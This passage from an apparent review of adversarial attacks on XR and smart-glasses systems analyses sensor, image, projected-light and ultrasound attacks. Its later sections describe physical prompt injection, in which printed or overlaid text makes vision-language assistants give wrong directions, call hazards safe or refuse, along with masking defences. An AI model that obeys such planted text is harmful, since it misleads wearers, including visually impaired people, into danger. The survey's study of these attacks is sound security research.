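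Xu and colleagues used four false directions, each 45 degrees up or down and 45 degrees left or right. With a limit of 8 and the smallest steps they tried, the output of the Full-Face network was on average 1.0 degree from the attacker's target, compared with 7.0 degrees for RT-GENE and 40.2 degrees for Gaze-Net. With a limit of 64, Gaze-Net also came within about 1 degree, but CA-Net, which combines the whole face with both eyes, stayed about 37 degrees away.

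A limit of 64 allows mid-grey pixels to become as dark as 64 or as bright as 192, a contrast of about 84 percent. Xu and colleagues found that perturbations made under large limits were sometimes obvious, and they tried adding a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also found that with very small steps the perturbation wasn't obvious even under a high limit. Many pixels may stay well below the limit. They judged how obvious the perturbations were by looking at sample images, not by testing viewers.

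Headset wearers don't look at the eye camera's images, so there would usually be no viewer to test, and wearers would notice only the effects of an attack. Someone who selects menu items by looking at them would immediately notice that the pointer was 45 degrees off, but might mistake an error of a few degrees for poor calibration. The experiments didn't measure either reaction, and these networks use images from ordinary cameras rather than cameras inside a headset.

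### Altering a record of eye movements

*Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling* (Hagestedt, Backes and Bulling, 2020) attacks classifiers that use eye movements to tell whether someone is reading a comic, a newspaper or a textbook. The data came from 20 people reading in virtual reality. The classifiers used 54 numbers calculated from each 45-second window of the recording, such as the average length of a pause in eye movement and the variation in pupil size.

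The attack changed these numbers step by step until the classifier gave a wrong answer or the change reached a maximum. Before the attack, the classifier was right roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. Under attack, its accuracy usually fell well below the one-third expected from guessing, though it stayed near 40 percent when the attacker tried to get newspapers classified as textbooks. The same altered data also reduced the accuracy of a second type of classifier, but rarely below the level of guessing.

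Hagestedt and colleagues measured the size of their alterations by comparing the Euclidean distance between an original sample and its altered version with the average distance between unaltered samples. Most alterations were smaller than this average. The standard is lenient because two unaltered samples may come from different people reading different things, so an altered sample could pass while differing from the original almost as much as a stranger's would. The attack also changed summary numbers directly, and the distance measure does not guarantee that real eye movements could have produced the resulting combination.

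The paper concludes that an attacker could tamper with such statistics "without the user noticing it". This is likely for a record the user never opens, but no user took part in the attack.

### Cybersickness: an effect the wearer can feel

*Securing Virtual Reality Experiences* (Kundu, Denton and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on sensor data in which people wore a headset. The researchers built a system to relieve cybersickness, the nausea, dizziness and eye strain that virtual reality can cause. A neural network rates the wearer's sickness as none, low, medium or high from eye and head movements. At a low rating, the headset blurs the scene away from the point of gaze. At a medium rating, it blurs the scene more generally, and at a high rating it narrows the field of view. The attacker alters the sensor data so that the network gives the wrong rating. A sick wearer may then get no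 relief, or a healthy one may suddenly find their view narrowed.

On recordings from 27 people, the best of three networks was right 91 percent of the time. Three standard gradient-based attacks cut its accuracy to 52, 28 and 16 percent. Random guessing among the four possible ratings would average 25 percent.

Kundu and colleagues call the changes "primarily imperceptible to the naked eye", but the correlations they report cast doubt on this. The correlation between original and altered data was 0.17 to 0.26 on these recordings and 0.13 to 0.21 on a second set. Adding faint noise to a signal that varies normally would leave the correlation close to 1. At 0.26, the original accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in the altered data. From plots, they judged the method with the lowest correlation to be one of the two that matched the original most closely. The wearer doesn't see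 either record, but an engineer who compared them might well see the difference.

For the headset test, 30 people rode a virtual roller coaster under three conditions, in varying order: without an attack, with one, and with an attack plus software designed to detect it. Every 30 seconds they rated their discomfort from 0 to 10. They couldn't see the change the attack made, but their average discomfort was 4.89 with the attack, compared with 1.89 without it and 1.91 with the detector running. The accompanying text gives a range of 2.12 to 2.69 for the attack condition, which conflicts with the reported average.

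Participants may have blamed their nausea on the roller coaster rather than on an attacker, which would make the attack unattributed. But one participant noticed that the headset was applying relief measures although he didn't feel sick, and another abandoned the ride in severe discomfort. The experiment was also a poor test of suspicion because the detector displayed a warning that named the attack. Anyone who tried the ride with the detector first already knew that attacks were possible. The questions afterwards asked about comfort and trust in the detector, not about what participants had thought was wrong.

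The detector tests whether software can notice the attacks. It distinguished attacked from clean data by how much each sensor reading contributed to the network's rating, with 87 percent accuracy on the first set of recordings and 92 percent on the second. It was trained on the same three attack methods it was tested on, so it might miss a new one.

### Moving points in a 3D scan

Augmented reality devices with depth sensors may represent an object as a point cloud, a set of positions on its surface. Liu, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive Local Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds for Augmented Reality*, made a recogniser misidentify such objects by moving a few of the points. In their illustration, the recogniser mistakes a chair for a toilet.

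Because points have no fixed order, stealth scores match each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. Let h(a) be the distance from a point a to that neighbour. For an original cloud x and an altered cloud x′,

Chamfer(x, x′) = max{ average of h² over x, average of h² over x′ }

Hausdorff(x, x′) = max{ largest h over x, largest h over x′ }.

Chamfer distance measures the typical displacement, while Hausdorff distance measures the largest. Suppose a cloud of 1,024 points fits in a sphere of radius 1, and the attacker pulls one point 0.3 away from all the others. The Chamfer distance is about 0.00009, but the Hausdorff distance is 0.3. On a chair a metre across, that point would stick out by 15 centimetres.

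The attack, AL-Adv, divides the point cloud into 32 regions. It scores each region by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that here measures how much the region adds to the recogniser's answer, averaged over combinations of the other regions. It then attacks only the five highest-scoring regions with repeated gradient steps, moving points further along the axes where the gradient is steeper. It balances the recogniser's error against both distances and the number of points moved.

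The tests used the recogniser PointNet and 25 computer-made 3D models from each of 40 classes. AL-Adv succeeded in 92.92 percent of cases while moving 40 of 1,024 points. The best of the nine rival methods succeeded in 89.38 percent and moved 36 points.

Liu and colleagues conclude that AL-Adv's changes to point clouds are hard to perceive, but one rival attack made smaller changes by both distance measures. Its Chamfer distance was 0.000155, against 0.000236 for AL-Adv, and its Hausdorff distance was 0.0188, against 0.0466. Seven of the nine rivals had a smaller Hausdorff distance than AL-Adv. If the 3D models fit in a sphere of radius 1, as is usual for PointNet, AL-Adv's Hausdorff distance corresponds to a bump of about 2.3 centimetres on a metre-wide chair. Someone might overlook a bump that size on an upholstered seat, but not on a tabletop.

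The experiments didn't ask people to judge the point clouds or use an augmented reality device. The distances would matter to someone wearing such a device only if an attacker built the altered chair. Liu and colleagues suggest this is easier when only a few regions change, but they didn't try it.

### Images altered to look natural

Some attacks aim for plausible images instead of small pixel changes. An early example in virtual reality is *Diffusion Attack* (2024), a two-page workshop paper at the IEEE's virtual reality conference. It argued that most attacks produced large printable distortions that people could easily spot. It proposed using style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, to hide the attack in a natural-looking design. The abstract gives no measurements to support its promise of "minimal detectability and maximum natural appearance".

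*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) described a trade-off in which gradient attacks can be strong but often produce images that look unnatural. Its method uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in stages, to keep each altered image close to the kind of picture the model has learned to produce. Other researchers had already used diffusion models for attacks.

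Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, partly converted an image to noise, altered this intermediate version and used a diffusion model to rebuild the picture. The resulting changes follow objects and textures instead of appearing as a fine grain. In one test, they designed the attack on one recogniser and tried it on ten others, whose average accuracy fell to 39 percent. The eleven recognisers had averaged 89 percent on unaltered images.

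Chen and colleagues used FID, where lower is better, to estimate how noticeable their diffusion attack would be to people. Their images scored 62.6, compared with 57.8 for unaltered images and 81.2 for a standard attack with a pixel limit. An attack that kept colour distance small scored 58.2 but hardly affected the other recognisers. By this measure, the diffusion attack produced images close to natural ones and remained strong.

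### What people said about the images

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 participants, recruited online, judge images altered by six attacks that have no pixel limit, including Chen and colleagues' method (there called DiffAttack). Candidates first had to pass a colour-vision check and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Each participant then rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs, plus six attention checks, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw the pictures one at a time, without the original.

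The researchers used an equivalence test, which assumes that real and altered images differ unless the data show that their average ratings lie within 0.2 points of each other. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, and it can't establish that an attack is imperceptible because a small or careless study may miss a difference that exists.

None of the six attacks passed, nor did a seventh that they tested later with 50 more people.

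| Attack | Kind of change | Participants | Success against the recogniser | Average rating of altered images | Average rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts all colours | 74 | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 61 | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions with realistic colours | 61 | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Rebuilds the image with a diffusion model | 50 | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
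| AdvPP | Samples images near the original | 50 | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Searches within a diffusion model | 50 | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Targets several recognisers with the smallest change that works | 50 | 4% | −0.52 | 0.49 |

The smallest gap, for GA-DMI-FSA, was still about 1 point, five times the tolerance. The two attacks that people found hardest to spot rarely worked. With AdvPP and ACA, participants also became less sure about the real photographs and took longer over the task, so convincing fakes can make people doubt genuine images.

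The automated scores matched human judgment poorly. Natural Color Fool came first on a combined ranking of these scores, although people found it the most obvious attack. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 image-by-image scores, including SSIM and LPIPS, with the human ratings of the six original attacks. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a learned score, whose rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv (1 would be perfect agreement) but close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA. SSIM's correlation for SemanticAdv was only 0.07. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given instructions similar to the participants', recognised about 89 to 95 percent of the altered images for four attacks but only 29 percent for AdvPP.

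These results don't show that every digital perturbation is visible. The recogniser had been trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, so attackers had to make larger changes than an ordinary model would require. The six main attacks also didn't limit how much a pixel's value could change, so the study doesn't establish how visible an 8/255 pattern is. Participants were looking for alterations, so the study tested whether the changes were imperceptible, not whether they were inconspicuous to someone busy with something else.

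Still, the study undermines the practice, which continues, of reporting a good score as evidence that people won't notice the change. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 18 diffusion-based attacks on image classifiers and compares attacks by five criteria, but visibility to people is not one of them.

### What a flat picture leaves out

The participants in *SCOOTER* looked at still pictures on their own computer screens, whereas a headset gives each eye its own image. A pattern added to only one of these images, or a different pattern in each, creates a mismatch that no real surface would produce, and the wearer may see shimmer or feel discomfort. Bhansali, Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration measured contrast perception on a Meta Quest 2 with one eye and with both. Perception with both eyes mostly followed the eye with the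 better image, so a pattern that is clear to one eye may remain visible with both open.

Head movement adds another cue, because a perturbation fixed to the camera image moves with the head while the room slides past behind it. If the attacker instead computes a new pattern for every frame, it may flicker. *elaTCSF* (Cai, Bozorgian et al., 2025) presents a model that predicts how visible flicker is from its brightness, its area and its distance from the centre of gaze. Research cited in *A Perceptual Model for Eccentricity-dependent Spatio-temporal Flicker Fusion* puts peak sensitivity to flicker between 20 and 50 degrees from that centre. A wearer could therefore notice a flickering pattern in their peripheral vision but stop seeing it when they look directly at it, which a test with small still images would not detect.

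Passthrough video is grainy in dim light, and a faint pattern that an attacker adds after capture could be hard to see in that grain, at least if it changes as randomly as real noise does. The headset's last-moment correction for head movement can also blur a pattern that depends on single pixels.

Longer exposure could make a perturbation more or less likely to be noticed. *SCOOTER*'s participants spent roughly ten seconds on each picture, while someone might wear a headset for an hour. If a wearer had a 1 percent chance of noticing a pattern in any given minute, and the minutes were independent, the chance of noticing it within the hour would be 45 percent. But the minutes aren't independent, because people get used to a constant flaw. A wearer who has accepted a grainy picture in the first minute may never think about it again.

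## Altered objects, text and light in the physical scene

An attacker who edits a file chooses the exact values that the recogniser receives, but a change to the physical scene depends on a printer or lamp, then on the victim's lens and image sensor, and each of them alters the pattern. People in the scene also see the change directly, often more sharply than the camera does.

### What survives the trip through a camera

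*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a pattern degrades when shown on a transparent screen in front of a camera. The screen's colours don't match the sensor's sensitivity, the lens blurs anything so close, and the camera then adjusts exposure and contrast, so a pattern copied straight from the computer fails. Distance, viewing angle and room light also change the image, and sensor noise can hide faint differences.

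Many attackers deal with this through a method called Expectation over Transformation, which designs one pattern for many conditions at once. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, give an objective of this kind. In the notation used earlier, it is

max over d in D of E over (x, y) and t of [ L(A(x, d, t), y) ].

Here t is a random draw of conditions, such as a rotation, and A inserts the pattern d into the picture x as it would look under those conditions. The software draws many scenes and conditions, averages the recogniser's loss L over them, adjusts the pattern to raise that average, and repeats. A pattern that works moderately well from every angle may score higher than one that works perfectly from the front but fails from the side.

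This averaging tends to make patterns more visible, because fine detail is the first thing a camera loses. Kwon (2026), in *SEOYUN*, a proposal for exam papers that smart glasses would refuse to answer, compares the eye with a simple camera. If the camera's view is θ degrees wide and N pixels across, one pixel at distance r covers

s = 2r · tan(θ/2) / N.

With Kwon's example values of 100 degrees and 4,032 pixels, a pixel covers 0.6 millimetres at 1 metre and 1.5 millimetres at 2.5 metres. A person with normal eyesight can resolve about 0.3 and 0.7 millimetres at those distances. The camera would therefore resolve dark and light stripes 1 millimetre wide at 1 metre but blur them into grey at 2.5 metres, while a person could see them at both distances. A pattern that works at both distances needs wider stripes, which are even easier to see. If the software shrinks the picture to 1,536 pixels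 across before analysing it, each pixel covers nearly 4 millimetres at 2.5 metres.

Kwon concludes that shrinking ordinary text isn't a convincing way for an attacker to write something that only cameras can read. The calculation doesn't rule out such an attack, because zoom, contrast and eyesight change the comparison. It also assumes that people see the scene directly. Someone looking through a headset with 25 pixels per degree would see less detail than Kwon's camera records, since that camera averages about 40.

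### Printed patches and natural-looking designs

Schack and colleagues printed patches that stop an object detector from recognising things nearby. Their standard patch took up a quarter of the picture's width, and smaller ones hid fewer objects. The standard patch still worked when they tilted it by up to about 40 degrees, but it failed when they rotated it by more than about 20 degrees in its own plane or when bright light overexposed the picture.

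They also tried to simulate the effect of a coloured lamp. They measured the detector's mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the patch hides more objects. It was 0.14 with simulated lighting but 0.40 with the real lamp, so the simulation greatly overstated the patch's effectiveness. An attacker who averages over simulated conditions can still end up with a patch that is both conspicuous and unreliable.

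Other researchers disguise the pattern as something people expect to see. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people recruited online looked at pictures one at a time and judged whether each looked natural. They said yes 19 percent of the time for pictures with a plain patch, 77 percent for those with a small pixel change and 81 percent for those with a pattern in a natural style. All three kinds of picture contained an attack, so these rates don't show how often people would have judged an unaltered picture natural.

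*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks with unaltered cars in simulated driving scenes. While a device tracked their gaze, 126 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and rated how natural it looked from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. The camouflage method was one of the five attacks, so it did not repeat its earlier success in this test.

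The same attack could look up to 35 percent more natural under different viewing conditions. Attacks looked more natural from farther away, although distance also makes most physical attacks less effective. The ranking of attacks changed with the viewpoint, so testing a single view could make almost any of them look good. People rated attacks as less natural when their gaze settled on the car, which suggests that many of these designs draw attention even though they are meant to go unnoticed.

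Li and colleagues also surveyed 48 physical attacks. Researchers claimed that 20 of them were natural or stealthy, but ran no experiment to support the claim for 11 of those 20. Only five evaluations involved human judges.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) disguises attacks on traffic signs as ageing and damage. Thirty-two people rated the pictures, and the damaged signs scored close to real ones. The statistical test showed that ratings differed somewhere among the four kinds of picture, but not whether damaged and real signs were equivalent, which a claim of imperceptibility would need. However, a worn sign only has to look plausible, since people see real worn signs every day.

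An attacker can also imitate a fault. Han and colleagues designed their transparent screen to produce what looks like colour fringing or distortion in the camera, so that the attack would be "unattributed" in the terms used here. This might suit a fixed camera that someone checks only after an accident, but a wearer would probably notice a screen clipped to their glasses.

### Projected light

A projector leaves no mark on the object, and the attacker can switch it off. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) designed a single projected pattern to fool several image classifiers from many viewpoints. They photographed an object from 18 positions under various projected patterns, then used the pictures to build a 3D model that predicts how the object will look under any projection. They then adjusted the pattern step by step, strengthening the attack if it was too weak or the colour change was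 still within a set limit, and otherwise making the pattern fainter.

The tests covered five scenes, each from 20 new viewpoints, with three classifiers. The pattern caused some error in 74.9 percent of trials and the intended error in 32.0 percent. The best earlier method for each goal reached 58.3 percent for any error and 18.8 percent for the intended one.

In a further experiment on three other scenes, a pattern designed for one viewpoint caused an error 51 percent of the time, with an average colour difference of 1.45. Designing the pattern for 18 viewpoints raised the success rate to 91 percent and the colour difference to 1.62. This made the attack much more reliable and the pattern only slightly more visible by this score. The result is a partial exception to *VIPA*'s own observation that subtle changes "rarely survive the distortions of real capture". The conditions were favourable,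 though. For one object, the test cameras were 63 to 75 centimetres away. The object had to stay still, and dark surfaces caused problems.

The researchers judged stealth only by image scores, without asking people. By a common rule of thumb, a colour difference of about 1 is just visible when two colours are side by side, so a careful viewer might notice an average difference of 1.6. The baseline also favours the attacker, because the stealth measure compares the attack with the same object under plain grey projector light. Someone who walked into the room might notice the projector before any change in its pattern. The classifiers were standard image models, the newest from 2023, not the vision-language models that answer questions in smart glasses.

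### Light that cameras register and people do not

People can't see infrared light, which could help hide an attack, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *ITPATCH* that most commercial cameras have filters that block it, which makes such attacks easy to counter.

Flicker is another possibility. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave stripes in the picture. In the simplified model that Kwon gives, if the lamp flickers f times a second and the camera takes t_r seconds to read a row, the stripes repeat every 1/(f · t_r) rows. An exposure of t_e seconds multiplies their contrast by

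|sin(π · f · t_e) / (π · f · t_e)|.

If the lamp flickers 1,000 times a second and the camera reads a row every 10 microseconds, the stripes repeat every 100 rows. An exposure of half a millisecond keeps about 64 percent of their contrast, but an exposure of 10 milliseconds covers ten flickers and removes them. The effect is therefore likely to be weakest in dim rooms, where cameras use long exposures. Kwon suggests flicker as a possible defence against cheating but reports no measurements.

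With either kind of light, the attack's stealth depends on the display. Someone wearing camera glasses doesn't see the stripes in the camera image, but someone using a video see-through headset may see them more clearly than anyone else in the room.

Yuan and colleagues applied fluorescent ink, which is transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow, to traffic signs and filmed them with a car's camera. In dim light of 200 lux, the glow caused a detector to report a nonexistent sign in about 98 percent of frames. The glow hid a real sign in 88 to 92 percent of frames at 200 lux, but in only 26 to 31 percent at 3,000 lux, because brighter surroundings wash out the glow.

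Despite the paper's title, the patch is invisible only before the attack starts. The ink absorbs ultraviolet light and emits red, green or blue light. This glow is visible light, so an ordinary camera can record it and people can see it. The attacker's real advantage is timing, because they can trigger the patch for one passing vehicle and leave the sign looking normal for everyone else.

### Instructions written into the scene

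Text avoids much of the difficulty of physical attacks because it is meant to be readable from a distance, at odd angles and in poor light. In a physical prompt injection, the attacker places text where a VLM's camera will capture it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to compute a delicate pattern or know how the model works.

*Devil in the Lens*, from July 2026, tests this on photographs from smart glasses. Its attacker doesn't know what the wearer will ask but can guess from the place, since people near stairs tend to ask whether the way is safe. A language model proposed short texts for each type of scene. The researchers tried them on digital images and printed the ones that worked best on average across a set of likely questions, rather than across camera conditions.

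Twelve VLMs were tested on more than 200 photographs of the printed texts, taken indoors with Meta smart glasses. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers. In the navigation task, an answer counted as a success only if it gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the planted text. The second condition matters for stealth because a wearer who hears that the assistant said "right" because of a note will know something is wrong.

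Distance had the largest effect. The most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, followed the text 67 percent of the time at 1 metre, 62 percent at 1.5 metres, 50 percent at 2 metres and 29 percent at 2.5 metres. GPT-4o fell from 26 percent at 1 metre to zero at 2.5 metres. Lighting and viewing angle mattered less. The attack's success rate against the same Qwen model fell from 55 to 48 percent in dim light, and from 61 to 52 percent when the camera viewed the text at 45 degrees.

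The researchers then compared the six tasks using only bright photographs taken within 2 metres. The table gives their results for the Qwen model. The averages over all 12 models are calculated from the published rates. The last column shows the effect of a defence that blurs suspicious text.

| What the text makes the model do | Qwen3-VL-235B | Average of 12 models | Average with text masking |
|---|---|---|---|
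| Refuse to analyse the scene | 100% | 34% | 4% |
| Give the wrong direction | 100% | 37% | 3% |
| Call a hazard safe | 100% | 49% | 8% |
| Describe a person negatively | 69% | 25% | 3% |
| Describe an event negatively | 8% | 12% | 2% |
| Use an offensive word | 27% | 7% | 0% |

The abstract of *Devil in the Lens* gives success rates of up to 96 percent in simulated settings and 60 percent in real ones. The 60 percent figure can't refer to the best single task, which reaches 100 percent in the table, and the main text doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it. The Qwen model averages 67 percent over the six tasks in good conditions and 61 percent over all frontal photographs, which is closer to the abstract's figure. The average over all models and tasks is only about 27 percent, so both figures in the abstract describe the worst case rather than a typical assistant.

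Newer models have since replaced the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in this test, but the results give little reason to assume that newer models are safer. Gemini 3 Flash resisted the refusal and safety attacks that usually defeated Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its failure rate in the navigation task was 54 percent, compared with 23 percent for the older model. In the digital tests, larger models were generally more vulnerable, possibly because they read text better.

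### Foreign languages and fluorescent ink

Most of the printed texts were in plain English, and *Devil in the Lens* describes its prompts as "relatively explicit and visually noticeable". It presents two versions as stealthier, one in Chinese or German and one in fluorescent ink, and claims that wearers don't notice them. The main text does not report any test of whether people noticed either version, or separate success rates for them.

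Everyone can see text in a foreign language, but its meaning is hidden from people who can't read it. Such text looks plausible in an airport but odd on the wall of a small office, and the concealment fails as soon as someone who knows the language reads it. A wearer who can't read the text may be especially likely to ask the glasses for a translation, which could expose the instruction unless the model obeys it instead of translating it.

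Changing the language can also weaken the attack. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared English text with Chinese, French and Spanish. GPT-4o followed English text 95 percent of the time and the other languages 87 to 88 percent. For GPT-4 Turbo, success dropped from 98 percent to between 19 and 24 percent. GPT-4o is the newer model, so the drop may shrink as models get better at handling other languages.

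The fluorescent prompts have the same weakness as the fluorescent traffic signs, because light that makes them legible to the camera does the same for anyone looking the same way. The attacker would have to turn on the lamp just as the wearer takes a picture, when the wearer is most likely to be looking at the scene. A short flash might still escape attention, but none of the studies considered here measured this on wearers.

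*Devil in the Lens* uses visually impaired people as its main example of users who rely on glasses for directions. Some of these wearers would not see the text at all, so an attacker could use ordinary black print, without special ink or a foreign language. Only a companion or passer-by could warn them.

### Legible is not the same as noticed

Ling and colleagues came closer to testing people. They printed instructions on everyday objects such as paper bags, books and posters, and photographed them with a camera on a small vehicle. Each instruction addressed the model by its assigned name, because the researchers had found that models were more likely to follow instructions that included the name. They chose text that a model could read reliably, and placed it where an open-source vision model's attention was highest.

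In the physical tests, six models followed the text in 80 to 98 percent of cases. These rates are not directly comparable with those in *Devil in the Lens*, because the tests counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the attacker's chosen word. The models were also given a role in which they had to act on what they observed. All six, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and early versions of Gemini, now have successors.

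Ten volunteers rated how legible the text was in the captured images, from 1 (unrecognisable) to 5 (very clear). At 1 metre they rated it 5, and the attack succeeded in 81 to 99 percent of cases. At 5 metres they rated it 2, and success fell to 5 to 36 percent. The ability of people and machines to read the text mostly declined together, which fits Kwon's calculation.

The volunteers' scores did not always match how often the models followed the text. In motion-blurred images, the text scored 2, but the models still followed it 25 to 55 percent of the time. At night it scored 3, and five of the six models followed it at least 87 percent of the time. These are the most promising conditions for text that a camera can read better than a person. But the volunteers were judging the camera's pictures, and someone standing in front of a paper bag doesn't see motion blur from the vehicle's camera.

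The ratings also measure how legible the text is, not whether people would notice it. A volunteer who has been told to look for text can rate it as perfectly clear, while a shopper might walk past the same bag without reading it. The shopper might also stop, because an order addressed to a machine is a strange thing to print on a bag. Ling and colleagues require the object to look natural in its surroundings, but they didn't test whether the writing on it aroused suspicion.

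### Stickers on a packet and faint text on a screen

In *Evil Vizier*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried attacks on complete devices, including Meta's assistant on its Ray-Ban glasses. In one example, a wearer looked at a packet of biscuits and asked how many calories it contained. The assistant named the product and said 170. After the researchers added stickers, it named a different brand and said 200. In another example, text on a computer screen made the assistant announce a sale at a cosmetics chain instead of describing the screen.

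The wearer could see the stickers and the screen in both cases. They might mistake the cosmetics advertisement for unwanted marketing by the glasses' maker and so not attribute it to an attacker. A wrong calorie count is harder to catch, because the wearer asked for it to avoid checking the packet.

The researchers also found dangerous errors without any attack. The assistant explained how to wash a pile of dishes without mentioning the mobile phone among them, and recommended a microwave time for a bowl that held a metal spoon. An attacker could exploit such failures just by arranging ordinary objects, which would be a physical version of the test set attack.

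The other three attacks are digital, and come from a malicious library inside an otherwise legitimate application:

- On Google's XR-Objects, which labels real objects in a phone's camera view, the library drew faint text over the screen. The application sent a screenshot that included this text to a Gemini model, which then gave the price of a drink as $9,999.
- On a Quest 3, the library waited for the wearer's question and sent a second one about a second later. The answer to the false question played over the real answer.
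- On a HoloLens 2, it added instructions to the wearer's request for a virtual object. The system then also created an invisible obstacle, for example, or recorded the wearer's location.

Digitally injected text, such as the faint text here, can be subtler than print because it can reach the model at much lower contrast without passing through a printer or a lens. The second question on the Quest is invisible, though the wearer may hear one answer cut off another. Zhang and colleagues describe the overlay as subtle to the user, but they present all these attacks as worked examples, without success rates or a test of whether wearers noticed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models behind two of the applications, now have successors.

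### Hiding the text from the model

The masking defence in *Devil in the Lens* works whether or not the wearer notices the attack. Software finds all the text in a photograph, and a small language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The defence blurs anything that scores above 0.7 before the main model receives the picture. Averaged over all models and tasks, this cut the attack's success rate from about 27 percent to 3 percent. The worst case was Claude Sonnet 4, which still called a hazard safe 23 percent of the time, down from 62 percent.

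The researchers also tried a defence that compares the model's internal representations of the original and blurred pictures and pulls back the parts that differ most. On the navigation task, it cut the attack's success rate from 35 to 8 percent for one model and from 4 percent to zero for another.

Masking text makes smart glasses less useful, because people often ask them about text. Ling and colleagues found that blocking all text gave the strongest protection but also removed the signs that a navigation assistant needs. Blocking only certain keywords preserved more signs but let more attacks through. Scoring each piece of text is a compromise between these two approaches. *Devil in the Lens* describes the harm to normal use as limited but gives no figure.

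The defence may also work best against the attacks that people would find strangest. The example prompts in *Devil in the Lens* are mostly commands, such as telling the model what to answer if someone asks about the exit. A printed notice that points the wrong way contains no command, so the software might give it a low score, and it would also look more ordinary to passers-by.

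## Sound and electromagnetic interference with motion tracking

Interference with a headset's motion sensors, unlike a printed notice, adds nothing visible to the scene, so the attacker mainly has to keep the wearer from noticing errors in how the virtual world moves.

### Why a small sensor error grows

Visual-inertial odometry is the technical name for head tracking that combines camera images with IMU readings. To get from acceleration to position, the software has to add up the readings twice. Over a short interval Δt,

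v′ = v + aΔt

p′ = p + vΔt + ½aΔt²,

where p is position, v is velocity and a is the acceleration left after the software has subtracted gravity. A constant error b in the acceleration therefore shifts the estimated position by ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.1 m/s² amounts to 5 centimetres after one second and 5 metres after ten.

False rotation also causes false movement, because the software uses its estimate of the headset's tilt to subtract gravity from the measured acceleration. A one-degree error in tilt makes part of gravity register as a sideways acceleration of about 0.17 m/s². That alone would shift the estimated position by about 9 centimetres in the first second.

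The cameras normally stop this growth. The software follows fixed points in the room, such as the corner of a picture frame, and corrects its estimate when those points don't move in the image as the inertial readings predict. *Siren Song* tested this by adding a constant error of 2.1 m/s² to one accelerometer axis in a ten-second recording of a four-metre walk. Without cameras, the position error would have reached about 105 metres, but the tracking program ORB-SLAM3 ended up only 1.1 metres off.

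The correction has limits. In *Understanding Sensor Vulnerabilities in Industrial XR Tracking*, Saha and Absur (2026) introduced faults into each type of sensor data. Camera faults typically caused errors of centimetres, while inertial faults sometimes caused errors of hundreds or thousands of metres. A wearer would notice an error that large, so a stealthy attacker has to keep the false motion small. It is hard to know in advance how small, because the point at which sensor errors make tracking collapse remains poorly defined (*Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments Under Sensor Degradation*, 2026).

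### How sound becomes false motion

A headset's accelerometer contains a microscopic mass on springs. When the headset accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the chip measures the displacement. Sound also shakes the mass. At most pitches the effect is negligible, but at the springs' natural frequency, called resonance, each push adds to the last, as with a child on a swing. *Siren Song* models the reading as

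s(t) + A cos(2πFt + φ),

where s(t) is the real acceleration and the second term is a vibration of strength A, frequency F and phase φ. Gyroscopes respond similarly, at frequencies of their own.

Such a vibration swings equally in both directions, but the readings may not average out because the chip takes them only at intervals. Suppose it takes 100 readings a second and the mass vibrates 1,000 times a second. The mass completes ten vibrations between readings, so the chip always measures it at the same point in its swing, and the vibration looks like a constant acceleration. At 1,001 vibrations a second, the readings trace a slow wave that repeats once a second. This effect, called aliasing, makes a vibration far faster than any head movement look like a head movement. A good filter before the sampling stage would remove the vibration, but some sensors let it through.

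A false rotation signal that oscillates at constant strength causes little lasting error, even if it is slow, because each false turn to the left cancels the previous one to the right. Jiang and colleagues made their sound fade, so each false turn was weaker than the one before and they no longer cancelled. If the false rotation peaks at a rate r and appears to oscillate f times a second, the leftover angle is about r/(2πf), so slower oscillations leave larger errors.

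The interference was tested on three tracking programs, using recordings from drones. In ORB-SLAM, one of the three, a slow wave raised the average position error from 15 to 40 centimetres. Faster waves of the same strength raised it to only 16 or 17 centimetres.

### Walking past the safety boundary

Jiang and colleagues report this work in *False Reality*, which covers five commercial devices: two Meta Quest 2 headsets with different software versions, a Quest 3, a PICO 4 Pro and a Google Cardboard. Twenty people aged 18 to 35 took part in the user study, each in one or more of three cases. They didn't know the study was about security.

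In the first case, ultrasound makes the headset register false backward movement. A wearer who walks forward then appears to move less in the virtual room than in the real one, and the virtual room and its safety boundary shift forward with them. The wearer keeps walking until they reach their virtual target, and the boundary warning comes too late. The attack disrupted position tracking in 68 of 80 attempts on four headsets. In tests of this kind, a mannequin wore the headset.

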